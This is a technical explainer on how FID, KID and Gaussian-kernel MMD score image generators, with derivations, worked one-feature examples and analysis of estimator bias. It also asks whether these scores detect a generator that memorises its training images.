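# FID and pretrained-feature MMD as scores for image generators, and whether they detect overfitting

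## What do FID and a feature-space MMD score, and what is overfitting in an image generator?

An image generator is a model that learns from a collection of pictures to produce new pictures of the same kind. To grade one, researchers usually generate a large batch of images and compute a single number for how closely it resembles a batch of real ones. The most common such number is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it, and *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) still calls it the de facto metric of the field. The main alternative is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a general statistical distance between two distributions. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues, 2018) turned it into an image score, the Kernel Inception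 Distance (KID).

Both scores are distances, so lower is better, and both tend to fall as the generated images become more realistic and varied. Researchers disagree about whether either score can be used to detect a generator that has copied its training images.

### Why not use likelihood?

Most of the work on these scores concerns generative adversarial networks (GANs) and diffusion models. In a GAN, one network turns random noise into images, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish those images from real ones. The first network learns to produce images that the discriminator misclassifies as real. A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it over many small steps to produce an image.

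Either kind of model defines a probability distribution over images, meaning that it produces some pictures often and others practically never. Such a distribution can be graded by its likelihood, the probability it assigns to real images not used in training. Ali Borji's survey *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) describes likelihood as the longstanding standard. Likelihood would also detect copying, because a model that could only return its training images would assign a probability of zero to every new photograph.

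Xu, Huang and colleagues (2018) point out in *An empirical study on evaluation metrics of generative adversarial networks* that the exact density of a generator's output is almost always intractable, while drawing samples from the generator is easy. Diffusion models allow bounds on the likelihood, but a score that compares them with GANs has to work from samples alone.

One workaround, the Parzen window estimate, places a small Gaussian on each generated image and measures the combined height of the Gaussians at the test images. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) showed that in high dimensions this estimate is generally far from the true value, even with a great many samples and even on CIFAR-10 patches of only 6 by 6 pixels. It also showed that a model that only redraws from a fixed set of cluster centres can score very well, so the estimate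 lacks the protection against stored images that true likelihood offers.

### From pixels to features

That leaves comparing one set of images with another. Comparing them pixel by pixel fails because shifting a photograph of a face four pixels to the left changes the values along every edge, though a viewer would hardly notice. Xu and colleagues measured this effect by taking two separate sets of 2,000 real images and, in one set, shifting a growing share of the images by up to 4 pixels or rotating them by up to 15 degrees. Every distance they computed on pixels indicated that the altered photographs came from a different distribution, but the same distances barely changed when computed on the internal activations of a trained network.

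Modern scores therefore work in two steps (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023, *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*). First, a pretrained network, the encoder, turns each image into a vector of numbers, called its features. The score then measures the distance between the features of the real images and those of the generated ones. FID uses the Fréchet distance, which depends only on the mean and covariance of each set of features. MMD instead compares average similarities between pairs of feature vectors, using a chosen function, the kernel, to define similarity.

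The score describes a whole set of images. *The FID Lottery* (2026), a study of the randomness in FID, computes the score from 50,000 generated images and stresses that it doesn't describe any single one of them. Copying happens in individual images, so copies can change the score only through their effect on the set as a whole.

The "Inception" in FID and KID is Inception-v3, a network trained to classify photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. Both scores represent an image by the 2,048 numbers from the network's last pooling layer, just before the classification. These features are meant to be similar for images with similar content, even for subjects such as faces that were not among the network's classes. Stein and colleagues describe this as an implicit and much disputed assumption.

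FID's predecessor did use the classifier's verdict. Salimans and colleagues proposed the Inception Score in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016) because GANs had no proper evaluation metric at all. Its formula is

$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\left(\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\right),$$

where $p(y\mid x)$ is the set of class probabilities that the network gives for a generated image $x$, $p(y)$ is their average over all generated images, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. The score is high when the network classifies each image with confidence and the images spread evenly over the classes. Here, higher is better.

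That formula doesn't use the real images. Heusel and colleagues show that the highest possible score is 1,000, reached by a set of 1,000 images, each from a different class and each recognised with certainty. Well-chosen training photographs would come close. On subjects outside ImageNet's classes, the score can become meaningless. When Bińkowski and colleagues scored generators of bedroom pictures, real bedroom photographs scored 2.36, while a GAN that had plainly failed, with an FID of 293 against 2.5 for the real photographs, scored 2.40. Heusel and colleagues designed FID largely so that the score would take the real images into account.

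### Which real images?

Four datasets recur in this literature. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 photographs, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes. CelebA holds more than 200,000 centred pictures of celebrities' faces. LSUN has around a million images for each of ten kinds of scene, but most authors use only the bedrooms. The usual version of ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and it is both a benchmark for generators and the data used to train Inception-v3.

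A generator is trained on a set of real images called the training set. Held-out images are real images from the same source that the generator never trained on. CIFAR-10 includes 10,000 of them, called "test" images, and ImageNet includes 50,000, called "validation" images. The reference set is the set of real images that the generated images are compared with. The definitions of FID and MMD don't specify whether it should be the training set or held-out images.

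In practice, the reference set is usually the training set. Heusel and colleagues compared 50,000 generated images with all the training images, and Yang and colleagues still describe computing reference statistics from the training set as standard. Bińkowski and colleagues instead used the held-out images for CIFAR-10. Lee and Pak (2026) remark in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* that researchers rarely justify their choice and often inherit it from earlier benchmarks.

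The choice of dataset can determine whether a score improves or worsens as images get better. Lee and Pak generated images with the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 15 to 50 denoising steps. More steps generally gave better images, according to a separate model of human preferences. FID improved with more steps when computed against two datasets of faces, but worsened against ImageNet and two other collections of mixed scenes. They found the same dependence on the dataset with KID, and with a different encoder.

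An image generator can be scored against either the training or the held-out images of a dataset. *Holographic generative flows with AdS/CFT* (2026) recomputed all its scores against held-out images; the values moved by a few tenths at most and no model changed rank. This supports the paper's comparison, but we would expect the same result from models that had not copied much, so it doesn't show that the choice is harmless in general.

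Yang and colleagues report that ImageNet's validation photographs have an FID of 1.68 against the training set, while many recent generators score around 1.5 or lower. They lowered one generator's FID to 0.72 by training it on FID directly. By this measure, the generated images are closer to the training set than the validation photographs are, although people can still easily tell them from real ones. Yang and colleagues attribute this to Inception-v3's dated features. They may well be right, but extensive copying of training images could also produce such a low FID, and FID alone would not be enough to tell the two cases apart.

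### Overfitting, copying and collapse

A generator overfits when it matches its training images more closely than it matches the distribution they came from. In the extreme case, called memorisation, it outputs exact or near copies of training images.

An exact copy matches a training image almost pixel for pixel. A near-copy has the same content but different pixels, such as the same bed in the same room with slightly different shading. Stein and colleagues call near-copying "reconstructive memory". They checked 100,000 images from each of 41 generators and found strong evidence of exact copies in most of the models trained on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet and LSUN bedrooms, they found no conclusive case of exact copying, but they found near-copies, which made up less than 0.5% of the output of one large diffusion model, DiT-XL-2. Their search was not designed to detect generators that paste together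 parts of several training images.

*Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026) uses a common rule for identifying copies, which classes a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image is less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. A copy should be much closer to its original than to any other training image. The rule can miss a copy whose original appears twice in the training set, because both distances are then tiny, and CIFAR-10 contains many duplicates.

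How much a model copies depends on how much data it had and how long it trained. In the same work, diffusion models trained on few images returned copies, while those trained on many produced new pictures. Models trained on an intermediate number of images did not copy, but their pictures were blurred. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) follows a diffusion model trained on 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. Early in training, it generated varied, good-looking pictures that were not copies, but by the end it was reproducing particular training images. Training for longer made the model worse, which is one practical reason to want a score that detects when a model starts copying.

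Mode collapse is a different fault, well known in GANs, in which the generator repeats a few prototypes and loses most of the variety of the real data. Xu and colleagues distinguish between a model that ignores some kinds of image entirely and one that blends several kinds into one average. Neither form requires copying, since the face a collapsed generator repeats may not exist in any dataset. A generator that does copy can still reproduce the full variety of its training set.

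There is good evidence that FID and MMD respond to a loss of realism or variety. Xu and colleagues simulated collapse by sorting real images into 50 clusters, then replacing whole clusters with their centres or deleting them. With features from a trained network, both distances rose as more clusters were replaced or deleted, whereas the Inception Score hardly reacted to the deletions. Heusel and colleagues found that FID rose steadily as they added noise, blur or black rectangles to pictures of faces.

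### The generator that only copies

A memoriser is a generator that only returns randomly chosen training images. Its output is realistic, because every image is a real photograph, and as varied as the training set. But it is useless as a generator, since anyone with the dataset could pick images from it at random. Would FID or MMD detect the memorisation?

Papers disagree about whether FID can detect overfitting. Woodland, Castelo and colleagues (2023) list a "capability to detect overfitting" among FID's merits in *Feature Extraction for Generative Medical Imaging Evaluation*, citing Borji's survey. Dziarmaga, Kądziołka and colleagues (2025) write in *PALATE* that FID "generally lacks the capacity to detect overfitting or sample memorization", and they think KID is no better. Stein and colleagues say that Fréchet distances were never designed to detect overfitting. *PRIVET* (2025), a paper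 on privacy leaks from generators, agrees and adds that FID often fails to do so. In the medical-imaging experiments of *A Calibrated Memorization Index (MI) for Detecting Training Data Leakage* (2026), FID and MMD even improved as the share of duplicated training images grew.

Some of this conflict comes from people describing different procedures. Xu and colleagues, who say these distances do detect overfitting, compute each one twice, once against the training images and once against held-out images, and call the difference a "generalization gap". They note that any reasonable distance computed against the training images alone should give a memoriser a score close to zero, the best possible. Most papers report a single FID, computed against the training set.

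## How is each score computed from the same features?

The encoder turns each image into a point in a space with one dimension for each feature. FID and MMD then use only the resulting points, one set from real images and one from generated images.

### FID from means and covariances

Let $m_r$ be the average of the real feature vectors and $m_g$ the average of the generated ones. Each is a list of 2,048 numbers. The covariance matrices $C_r$ and $C_g$ have one entry for every pair of features, which records how strongly the two features rise and fall together from image to image. The diagonal entries are the variances of the single features. Each matrix is symmetric, which leaves about 2.1 million distinct entries. Heusel and colleagues combine the four quantities in one formula:

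$$\mathrm{FID} = \|m_g - m_r\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(C_g + C_r - 2\,(C_g C_r)^{1/2}\big).$$

The first term is the squared straight-line distance between the two means. In the second, $\mathrm{Tr}$ (the trace) adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix, and $(C_g C_r)^{1/2}$ is the matrix that gives $C_g C_r$ when multiplied by itself. If the two covariances are equal, the square root is $C_r$ and the second term is zero. If they differ but the two clouds have the same principal axes, the second term is the sum, over those axes, of the squared difference between the clouds' standard deviations.

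The off-diagonal covariance entries can raise the FID even when each feature has the same mean and variance in both sets. Suppose there are only two features, each with mean 0 and variance 1 in both sets, but their correlation is 0.6 in the real images and −0.6 in the generated ones. Along the two diagonals of the feature plane, the real features have variances of 1.6 and 0.4, while the generated features have variances of 0.4 and 1.6. Each diagonal contributes $(\sqrt{1.6}-\sqrt{0.4})^2 = 0.4$, so the FID is 0.8.

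To reach the formula, Heusel and colleagues started from the fact that two distributions are the same exactly when every function in a rich enough family has the same average under both. They chose polynomials as the family and applied them to features rather than pixels, reasoning that this would better capture what matters for vision. "For practical reasons" they kept only the first two degrees, which amount to the mean and the covariance. They then treated the features as Gaussian because the Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, making it the choice that adds the fewest assumptions beyond those two quantities.

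Inception-v3's features are not Gaussian. Bińkowski and colleagues point out that the network replaces negative values with zero, so its features are never negative, and about 2% of them are typically exactly zero. FID is still well defined, since any set of vectors has a mean and a covariance, but the non-Gaussian shape affects what the score means.

### Why the formula is a Wasserstein distance

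For two Gaussians, the formula equals the squared Wasserstein-2 distance, which measures how far you have to move one distribution to turn it into the other. A matching pairs every point $x$ of the first distribution with a point $y$ of the second, using up both distributions completely. The squared Wasserstein-2 distance is the smallest average of $\|x-y\|^2$ over the matched pairs that any matching can achieve. The name "Fréchet" comes from a 1957 paper in which the mathematician Maurice Fréchet studied this way of comparing probability distributions, as Wu recounts in a history of the various Fréchet distances.

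With a single feature, the derivation takes a few lines. Let $x$ have mean $a$ and standard deviation $s$, let $y$ have mean $b$ and standard deviation $t$, and let $r$ be the correlation between $x$ and $y$ under a given matching. Then

$$\mathbb{E}(x-y)^2 = (a-b)^2 + s^2 + t^2 - 2\,s\,t\,r.$$

Only $r$ depends on the matching, so the matching with the highest correlation gives the smallest mean squared distance. Two Gaussians reach $r = 1$ when each $x$ is matched with the $y$ that lies the same number of standard deviations from its own mean. The mean squared distance is then $(a-b)^2 + (s-t)^2$, which is the FID formula for one feature.

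The same argument works in many dimensions. The product $s\,t\,r$ becomes the trace of the matrix of covariances between $x$ and $y$, and its largest possible value is $\mathrm{Tr}\,(C_g C_r)^{1/2}$. Gaussians can attain this value because a linear map can turn any Gaussian into any other. Wu credits this multivariate result to Dowson and Landau.

For distributions that are not Gaussian, a theorem by Gelbrich, which Wu also describes, shows that the FID formula gives a lower bound on the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the two sets of features. A high FID therefore means that the features differ, apart from sampling error, but an FID of zero means only that their means and covariances agree. Papers report FID as a squared distance, without taking a final square root.

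### MMD as the largest difference in averages

Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, developed the MMD as a way to decide whether two samples come from the same distribution. Take any function $f$ that assigns a number to each feature vector, average it over the generated distribution $P$ and over the real distribution $Q$, and subtract. If $P$ and $Q$ are the same, the difference is zero whatever $f$ is. The MMD is the largest difference that any function in a chosen class $\mathcal{F}$ can produce:

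$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}} \big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\,f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\,f(y)\big).$$

The MMD's usefulness depends on the class $\mathcal{F}$. If $\mathcal{F}$ contained every bounded continuous function, the MMD would be zero only for identical distributions. But for any two samples without a point in common, some function in the class would equal 1 at every generated point and 0 at every real point, so the samples would look as different as possible. The class has to be large enough to tell distributions apart, but smooth enough that its functions can't single out individual points.

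A kernel supplies such a class. *The Maximum Mean Discrepancy for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gretton, 2018) builds up the idea from simple cases. If two distributions of a number $x$ have different means, comparing the averages of $x$ is enough to tell them apart. If the means agree but the variances differ, comparing the averages of $x^2$ works. A normal and a Laplace distribution (which has a sharper peak and heavier tails) can have the same mean and variance, so telling them apart requires other functions of $x$.

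So we put many such functions into one long list, $\varphi(x)$, and compare the average list for $P$ with the average list for $Q$. A kernel is the dot product of two of these lists, $k(x,y) = \varphi(x)\cdot\varphi(y)$. It often has a short formula even when the lists are infinitely long, so we can compute it without writing them out.

The class $\mathcal{F}$ consists of weighted sums of the entries of $\varphi$, with the squares of the weights adding up to at most 1. For a function like this, the difference in averages is the dot product of its weights with $\mu_P - \mu_Q$, where $\mu_P$ and $\mu_Q$ are the two average lists. A dot product with a vector of length at most 1 is largest when the two vectors point the same way, and it then equals the length of $\mu_P - \mu_Q$. Squaring that length and multiplying out gives a formula in kernel averages:

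$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y).$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from $P$, and $y$ and $y'$ from $Q$. The formula adds the average similarity of two generated images to that of two real images, then subtracts twice the average similarity of a generated image and a real one. The result tends to be large if generated images resemble one another more than they resemble real ones.

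To estimate this from samples, Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues replace each expected value with an average over pairs of images:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}{}^2 = A_{gg} + A_{rr} - 2\,A_{gr}.$$

$A_{gg}$ is the average similarity over all pairs of two different generated images, $A_{rr}$ is the same for the real images, and $A_{gr}$ is the average over all pairs of one generated and one real image. The first two averages leave out the pairs that compare an image with itself. Those pairs would inflate the within-set similarity, since two independent draws are rarely the same image. Leaving them out makes the estimator unbiased, meaning that its average over many samples equals the true value, which is not true of FID. The estimate can therefore be negative, because when $P$ and $Q$ are identical the true value is zero and the estimates have to fall on both sides of it.

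The derivation also identifies the function in $\mathcal{F}$ that produces the largest difference. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues call it the witness function. Up to a constant factor, its value at a point $t$ is

$$f^*(t) = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,t) - \mathbb{E}\,k(y,t),$$

the average similarity of $t$ to generated images minus its average similarity to real ones. It is positive where the generator produces too much and negative where it produces too little. They plotted it for a normal against a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance, using 20,000 samples. The curve was negative at the centre and in the tails, where the Laplace density is higher, and positive in between. FID has no direct counterpart to this, because two means and two covariances don't say which regions of the feature space are over-represented.

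### KID and the first three moments

The simplest kernel is the plain dot product $x\cdot y$. Its squared MMD is $\|m_g - m_r\|^2$, exactly the first term of FID. KID uses a richer kernel on the same Inception-v3 features:

$$k(x,y) = \left(\frac{x\cdot y}{d} + 1\right)^3, \qquad d = 2048.$$

Bińkowski and colleagues chose this kernel, the default polynomial kernel in the software library scikit-learn, partly because it left no parameters to tune. They were also testing GANs trained to minimise an MMD with other kernels, and wanted a score not too closely related to what those GANs had optimised.

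Multiplying out the cube shows what KID compares:

$$k(x,y) = 1 + \frac{3}{d}\,(x\cdot y) + \frac{3}{d^2}\,(x\cdot y)^2 + \frac{1}{d^3}\,(x\cdot y)^3.$$

Each power of the dot product is itself a sum of products. For example, $(x\cdot y)^2$ is the sum of $(x_i x_j)(y_i y_j)$ over all pairs of features $i$ and $j$. Put these terms into the formula for the squared MMD and take averages. The constant 1 cancels, and each remaining term becomes a squared difference:

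$$\mathrm{KID} = \frac{3}{d}\,\|\Delta M_1\|^2 + \frac{3}{d^2}\,\|\Delta M_2\|^2 + \frac{1}{d^3}\,\|\Delta M_3\|^2.$$

$\Delta M_1$ is the difference between the two mean vectors. $\Delta M_2$ is the difference between the two tables of averages of $x_i x_j$, and $\Delta M_3$ is the same for products of three features, $x_i x_j x_k$. The double bars mean that every entry is squared and the squares are added up. No product of four or more features appears, so KID compares only the first three moments. Computing the kernel directly avoids averaging each of the more than 1.4 billion distinct products of three features.

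If the true KID is zero, the expansion implies that the means and second moments agree, so the covariances agree and the FID is also zero. The FID can be zero when the true KID is not, because third moments can differ while means and covariances match.

When the scores aren't zero, FID and KID give different weights to the same faults. FID compares standard deviations, whereas KID compares averages of squares and products, which grow faster than standard deviations. The scores are also on very different scales. Among the bedroom generators that Bińkowski and colleagues scored, the best had an FID of 31.95 and a KID of 0.028, and the one that had plainly failed had a KID of 0.370.

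### A worked example with one feature

Suppose the encoder gives a single number for each image, and the real images' features follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. Consider two generators whose features are far from normally distributed. Generator A's features are +1 or −1 with equal probability. Generator B's features are 2 with probability 1/5 and −1/2 with probability 4/5.

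The mean for A is plainly 0, and its variance is 1 because every value squares to 1. For B, the mean is $\tfrac15\cdot 2 - \tfrac45\cdot\tfrac12 = 0$ and the variance is $\tfrac15\cdot 4 + \tfrac45\cdot\tfrac14 = 1$. The higher moments separate them:

| | Mean | Average of $x^2$ | Average of $x^3$ | Average of $x^4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
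| B | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 3.25 |

FID uses only the first two columns, so it is $(0-0)^2 + (1-1)^2 = 0$ for both generators. The true squared Wasserstein-2 distances from the normal distribution are about 0.40 for A and 0.60 for B. Gelbrich's lower bound holds here, but it is uninformative because it equals 0 and a squared distance is never negative.

With $d = 1$, KID's kernel is $(xy+1)^3$, and the squared MMD is three times the squared difference in the first column, plus three times that in the second, plus the squared difference in the third. This gives $3\cdot 0 + 3\cdot 0 + 0 = 0$ for A and $3\cdot 0 + 3\cdot 0 + 1.5^2 = 2.25$ for B. The cubic kernel detects B's lopsidedness. It doesn't distinguish A from the normal distribution, because both are symmetric and their moments differ only from the fourth onwards.

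Now take a Gaussian kernel of width $\sigma = 1$,

$$k(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{(x-y)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

and compute the three averages for A.

- Two draws from A are equal half the time, with similarity 1, and lie 2 apart half the time, with similarity $e^{-2} = 0.1353$. The average is 0.5677.
- The difference between two standard normal draws has variance 2, which gives an average similarity of $1/\sqrt{3} = 0.5774$.
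- A draw from A and a standard normal draw have an average similarity of $e^{-1/4}/\sqrt{2} = 0.5507$.

The squared MMD is $0.5677 + 0.5774 - 2\times 0.5507$, or about 0.044. The same steps give about 0.105 for B. MMD with a Gaussian kernel therefore distinguishes both generators from the real data.

The witness function for A shows where the 0.044 comes from. It is −0.10 at zero, where A never produces anything, rises to about +0.06 at ±1.5, and is slightly negative again in the tails, at ±3. Its average is 0.017 over A and −0.027 over the normal distribution, a difference of 0.044.

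### Why a Gaussian kernel separates any two distributions of features

A kernel is characteristic if its MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Polynomial kernels are not characteristic. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues give the example of a polynomial kernel of degree two, which can't distinguish distributions with equal means and variances but different kurtosis, a measure based on the fourth moment. KID's kernel has degree three, so it can't distinguish distributions whose first three moments match, as generator A shows. CMMD, a later score that uses features from the image-and-text network CLIP, has a Gaussian kernel, which is characteristic.

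The clearest explanation uses waves. The characteristic function of a distribution is the average of the wave $e^{i\omega\cdot x}$ over that distribution, computed for every frequency $\omega$. It determines the distribution completely, so two different distributions must differ at some frequencies. Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues (2009), in *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures*, consider kernels that depend only on the difference $x - y$, and show that for these

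$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \int |\phi_P(\omega) - \phi_Q(\omega)|^2 \, d\Lambda(\omega),$$

where $\phi_P$ and $\phi_Q$ are the two characteristic functions and the weighting $\Lambda$ is the Fourier transform of the kernel. They prove that a bounded, continuous kernel of this kind is characteristic if and only if the weighting covers the whole range of frequencies, with no band left out. The Fourier transform of a Gaussian is another Gaussian, which is positive everywhere. Any difference between two distributions therefore adds something to the integral, and nothing can cancel it, because the integrand is a square.

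Even with a characteristic kernel, the MMD between two clearly different distributions can be arbitrarily small. Sriperumbudur and colleagues show this by constructing distributions that differ only at high frequencies, where the kernel gives little weight. In finite samples, sampling noise hides such a difference. A characteristic kernel therefore guarantees that the true MMD is above zero when the distributions differ, but not that an estimate will detect the difference.

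The guarantee also applies only to the features. A colour image 256 pixels square consists of 196,608 numbers, and the encoder reduces them to 2,048, so many different images must have the same or nearly the same vector. Bińkowski and colleagues note that KID can be seen as an MMD on the images themselves, with the kernel $K(a,b) = k(\phi(a),\phi(b))$, where $\phi$ is now the encoder. Even if $k$ is characteristic on vectors, $K$ need not be characteristic on images. If a generator replaced every image with a different one that has the same features, FID would not change, and neither would the MMD for any choice of $k$. A better distance can't fix this, because the limitation comes from the encoder.

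### What the width of the kernel does

The width $\sigma$ sets the distance at which two feature vectors stop counting as similar. Under a Gaussian kernel, two points have a similarity of 0.61 at a distance of $\sigma$, 0.14 at $2\sigma$, and 0.01 at $3\sigma$. Points much closer together than $\sigma$ have a similarity near 1, so rearranging a distribution's mass at that finer scale barely changes the MMD.

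Recomputing the worked example with other widths shows how strong the effect is:

| Width $\sigma$ | Squared MMD for A | Squared MMD for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.449 | 0.604 |
| 0.5 | 0.234 | 0.330 |
| 1 | 0.044 | 0.105 |
| 3 | 0.00007 | 0.0009 |
| 10 | 0.000000007 | 0.0000009 |

At a width of 10, the kernel is still characteristic and both distances are positive, but A's is too small to distinguish from zero with any realistic sample. Widening the kernel also raises B's score relative to A's, from about a third higher at the narrowest width to about 130 times higher at the widest. A wide kernel responds mostly to differences in the low moments, and B first differs from the normal distribution at the third moment, while A first differs at the fourth.

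The pattern follows from the wave formula, in which a Gaussian kernel of width $\sigma$ weights the frequencies by a bell curve with standard deviation $1/\sigma$. The characteristic function of A is $\cos\omega$ and that of the standard normal is $e^{-\omega^2/2}$. At $\omega = 0.3$ the two differ by less than 0.001, while at $\omega = \pi$ they are −1 and 0.007. A kernel of width 10 gives almost all its weight to frequencies below 0.3, so it gives very little to the frequencies where A and the normal distribution differ noticeably.

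A kernel can also be too narrow. The table gives distances between whole distributions, and A and B repeat exact values, but in a finite sample of image features two vectors almost never coincide. With a narrow enough kernel, every pair of different images has a similarity of practically zero, so the estimated MMD is practically zero whatever the generator does. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues note that the estimate vanishes for both very narrow and very wide kernels. As a compromise, they set $\sigma$ to the median distance between points in the two samples combined. They call this a heuristic and leave the best choice open.

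In high dimensions, the usable range of widths is narrow. If 2,048 features were independent standard normal variables, two random vectors would nearly always lie between 61 and 67 apart. A kernel of width 1 would give such a pair a similarity of about $e^{-2048}$, which a computer rounds to zero. The median rule would set the width to about 64, giving a similarity of 0.61. Bińkowski and colleagues found this rapid decay a serious problem when training GANs with an MMD. They preferred the rational quadratic kernel, $(1 + \|x-y\|^2/2\alpha)^{-\alpha}$, a blend of Gaussian kernels of many widths. It is also characteristic and falls off much more slowly with distance.

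KID's cubic kernel has no width, but the fixed factors in its expansion and the typical size of the features still determine how much each moment counts. Adding the same constant to every real and generated feature changes KID but not FID, because KID takes its moments around zero rather than the mean.

### Computing costs

For $n$ real and $n$ generated images with $d$ features each, computing the MMD requires the similarity of every pair of images. Each similarity takes about $d$ multiplications, so the number of operations grows as $n^2 d$. For FID, each image contributes to all $d^2$ entries of a covariance matrix, and the matrix square root takes on the order of $d^3$ steps, so the number of operations grows as $nd^2 + d^3$.

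Whether FID or the full MMD takes less computation depends on the number of images. Ignoring constant factors, the full MMD takes $n^2 d$ operations and FID takes $nd^2 + d^3$, for $n$ images and $d$ features. With 50,000 images and 2,048 features, that is about 5 trillion for the full MMD and 220 billion for FID, a difference of over 20 times. With 1,000 images, the full MMD takes less computation, at about 2 billion operations against 13 billion. The two are equal at roughly 3,300 images.

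Bińkowski and colleagues recommend computing the MMD on small subsets and averaging the results, which works because each subset gives an unbiased estimate. Their KID values are averages over 100 random subsets of 1,000 images, which takes about as many operations as one FID on 50,000 images. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues also describe a version whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of images. It needs much more data to reach the same accuracy, which matters mostly when real images are scarce, because a generator can produce as many images as needed.

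## How many images does each score need?

FID and MMD are defined on whole distributions, but researchers have to estimate them from samples. These estimates can have bias, meaning that their average differs from the true value, and variance, meaning that individual estimates differ from that average by chance. FID's main problem is bias. KID is unbiased, but its estimates vary more.

### Why FID comes out too high

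Suppose a generator is perfect, so its true FID is zero. Two finite sets of images will still have slightly different means and covariances by chance. Because FID can't be negative, these differences push the average estimate above zero.

Both terms of the formula bias the estimated FID upward when the true FID isn't zero. If a feature has variance $\sigma^2$, its average over $m$ images has variance $\sigma^2/m$, which adds $\sigma^2/m$ to the expected squared distance between the means. The covariance term subtracts a square root, and it subtracts too little on average because the average square root of a noisy quantity is lower than the square root of its average. For example, if a variance of 1 is estimated as 0.5 half the time and 1.5 the other half, the square roots average 0.966 instead of 1.

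With enough images, the bias is nearly proportional to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of images. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) compared sets of real CIFAR photographs with each other and got an FID of 24.3 with 2,000 images on each side and 1.99 with 25,000. Two sets of 2,500 ImageNet photographs had an FID of 19.5. Multiplying each FID by the number of images per side gives between 48,000 and 50,000 in all three cases. By this arithmetic, about 0.5 of the FID of 1.68 between ImageNet's validation and training photographs comes from the limited number of validation images. The FID of a generator scored with 50,000 images has a similar bias.

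The bias is large because an encoder produces many features. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that for Gaussian features on a fixed scale, the worst-case bias grows as $d^2/n$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of images. Doubling the number of features can therefore quadruple the bias. The random error grows more slowly with $d$, so repeated measurements can agree closely and all be far too high.

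Bińkowski and colleagues compared CIFAR-10's training and test photographs, which should have a true distance close to zero. KID was essentially zero by 2,000 images, but FID was still about 8.1 and falling at 10,000, the size of the whole test set. Chen's figures imply an FID of about 4.9 at that size. Part of the difference may arise because Bińkowski and colleagues drew images with replacement, which repeats some of them, though they report similar results without it.

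### Why no estimator of FID is unbiased

A better formula can reduce FID's bias, but Bińkowski and colleagues proved that no formula can remove it for all distributions. Their argument uses a mixture, which draws each image from one distribution with probability $\alpha$ and from another with probability $1-\alpha$.

An estimator is a function of $n$ images. Its average over samples from the mixture is a sum over the ways the $n$ images could have come from the two distributions, with each term weighted by a probability such as $\alpha^3(1-\alpha)^{n-3}$. The average is therefore a polynomial in $\alpha$ of degree at most $n$. If the estimator were unbiased, its average would equal the true FID for every $\alpha$, so the true FID would also have to be a polynomial.

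A single feature is enough to show that it isn't. Let the two distributions be normal with mean 0 and variances of 4 and 1, and let the real images follow the standard normal distribution. The mixture has variance $1+3\alpha$, so

$$\mathrm{FID}(\alpha) = \big(\sqrt{1+3\alpha}-1\big)^2 = 2 + 3\alpha - 2\sqrt{1+3\alpha}.$$

The square root is not a polynomial, so no estimator can be unbiased for every $\alpha$, however many images it uses. The squared MMD can be estimated without bias from just two images from each distribution, because it averages similarities over pairs of images and is therefore quadratic in $\alpha$.

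The proof does not rule out an estimator that is unbiased only for normal distributions. Such an estimator would be of little practical use, because Inception-v3's features are not normal.

Because KID is unbiased, it is sometimes negative. Chen obtained −0.00032 for an artificial set of features built to match the real features' mean and covariance. A negative KID means only that the estimate is too close to zero for its sign to matter, not that the generated images are better than real ones.

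### When the worse generator gets the better FID

FID's bias depends on the generator, so rankings can be wrong even when every generator is scored on the same number of images. Bińkowski and colleagues constructed two examples in which the bias reverses the ranking.

In the simpler example, each image has one feature. Its values for real images follow the standard normal distribution, whose mean and variance we assume are known exactly. One generator matches this distribution perfectly. The other has the right mean but a standard deviation of $1 - 1/m$, where $m$ is the number of generated images. With $m = 10$, its standard deviation is 0.9 and its true FID is $(1-0.9)^2 = 0.01$.

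For a generator with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$, the expected estimate is

$$\frac{s^2}{m} + \big(s^2 + 1 - 2\,d_m\,s\big).$$

The first part comes from random error in the mean. The second is the expected squared difference between the estimated standard deviation and 1. The factor $d_m$, which is 0.9727 for ten images, corrects for a sample's standard deviation being slightly too small on average.

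| Generator | True FID | Error in the mean | Standard deviation term | Expected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect ($s = 1$) | 0 | 0.100 | 0.055 | 0.155 |
| Too narrow ($s = 0.9$) | 0.01 | 0.081 | 0.059 | 0.140 |

The worse generator's expected score is about 0.014 lower. Its features vary less, so its sample mean is more accurate, and this lowers its score by more than its true fault raises it.

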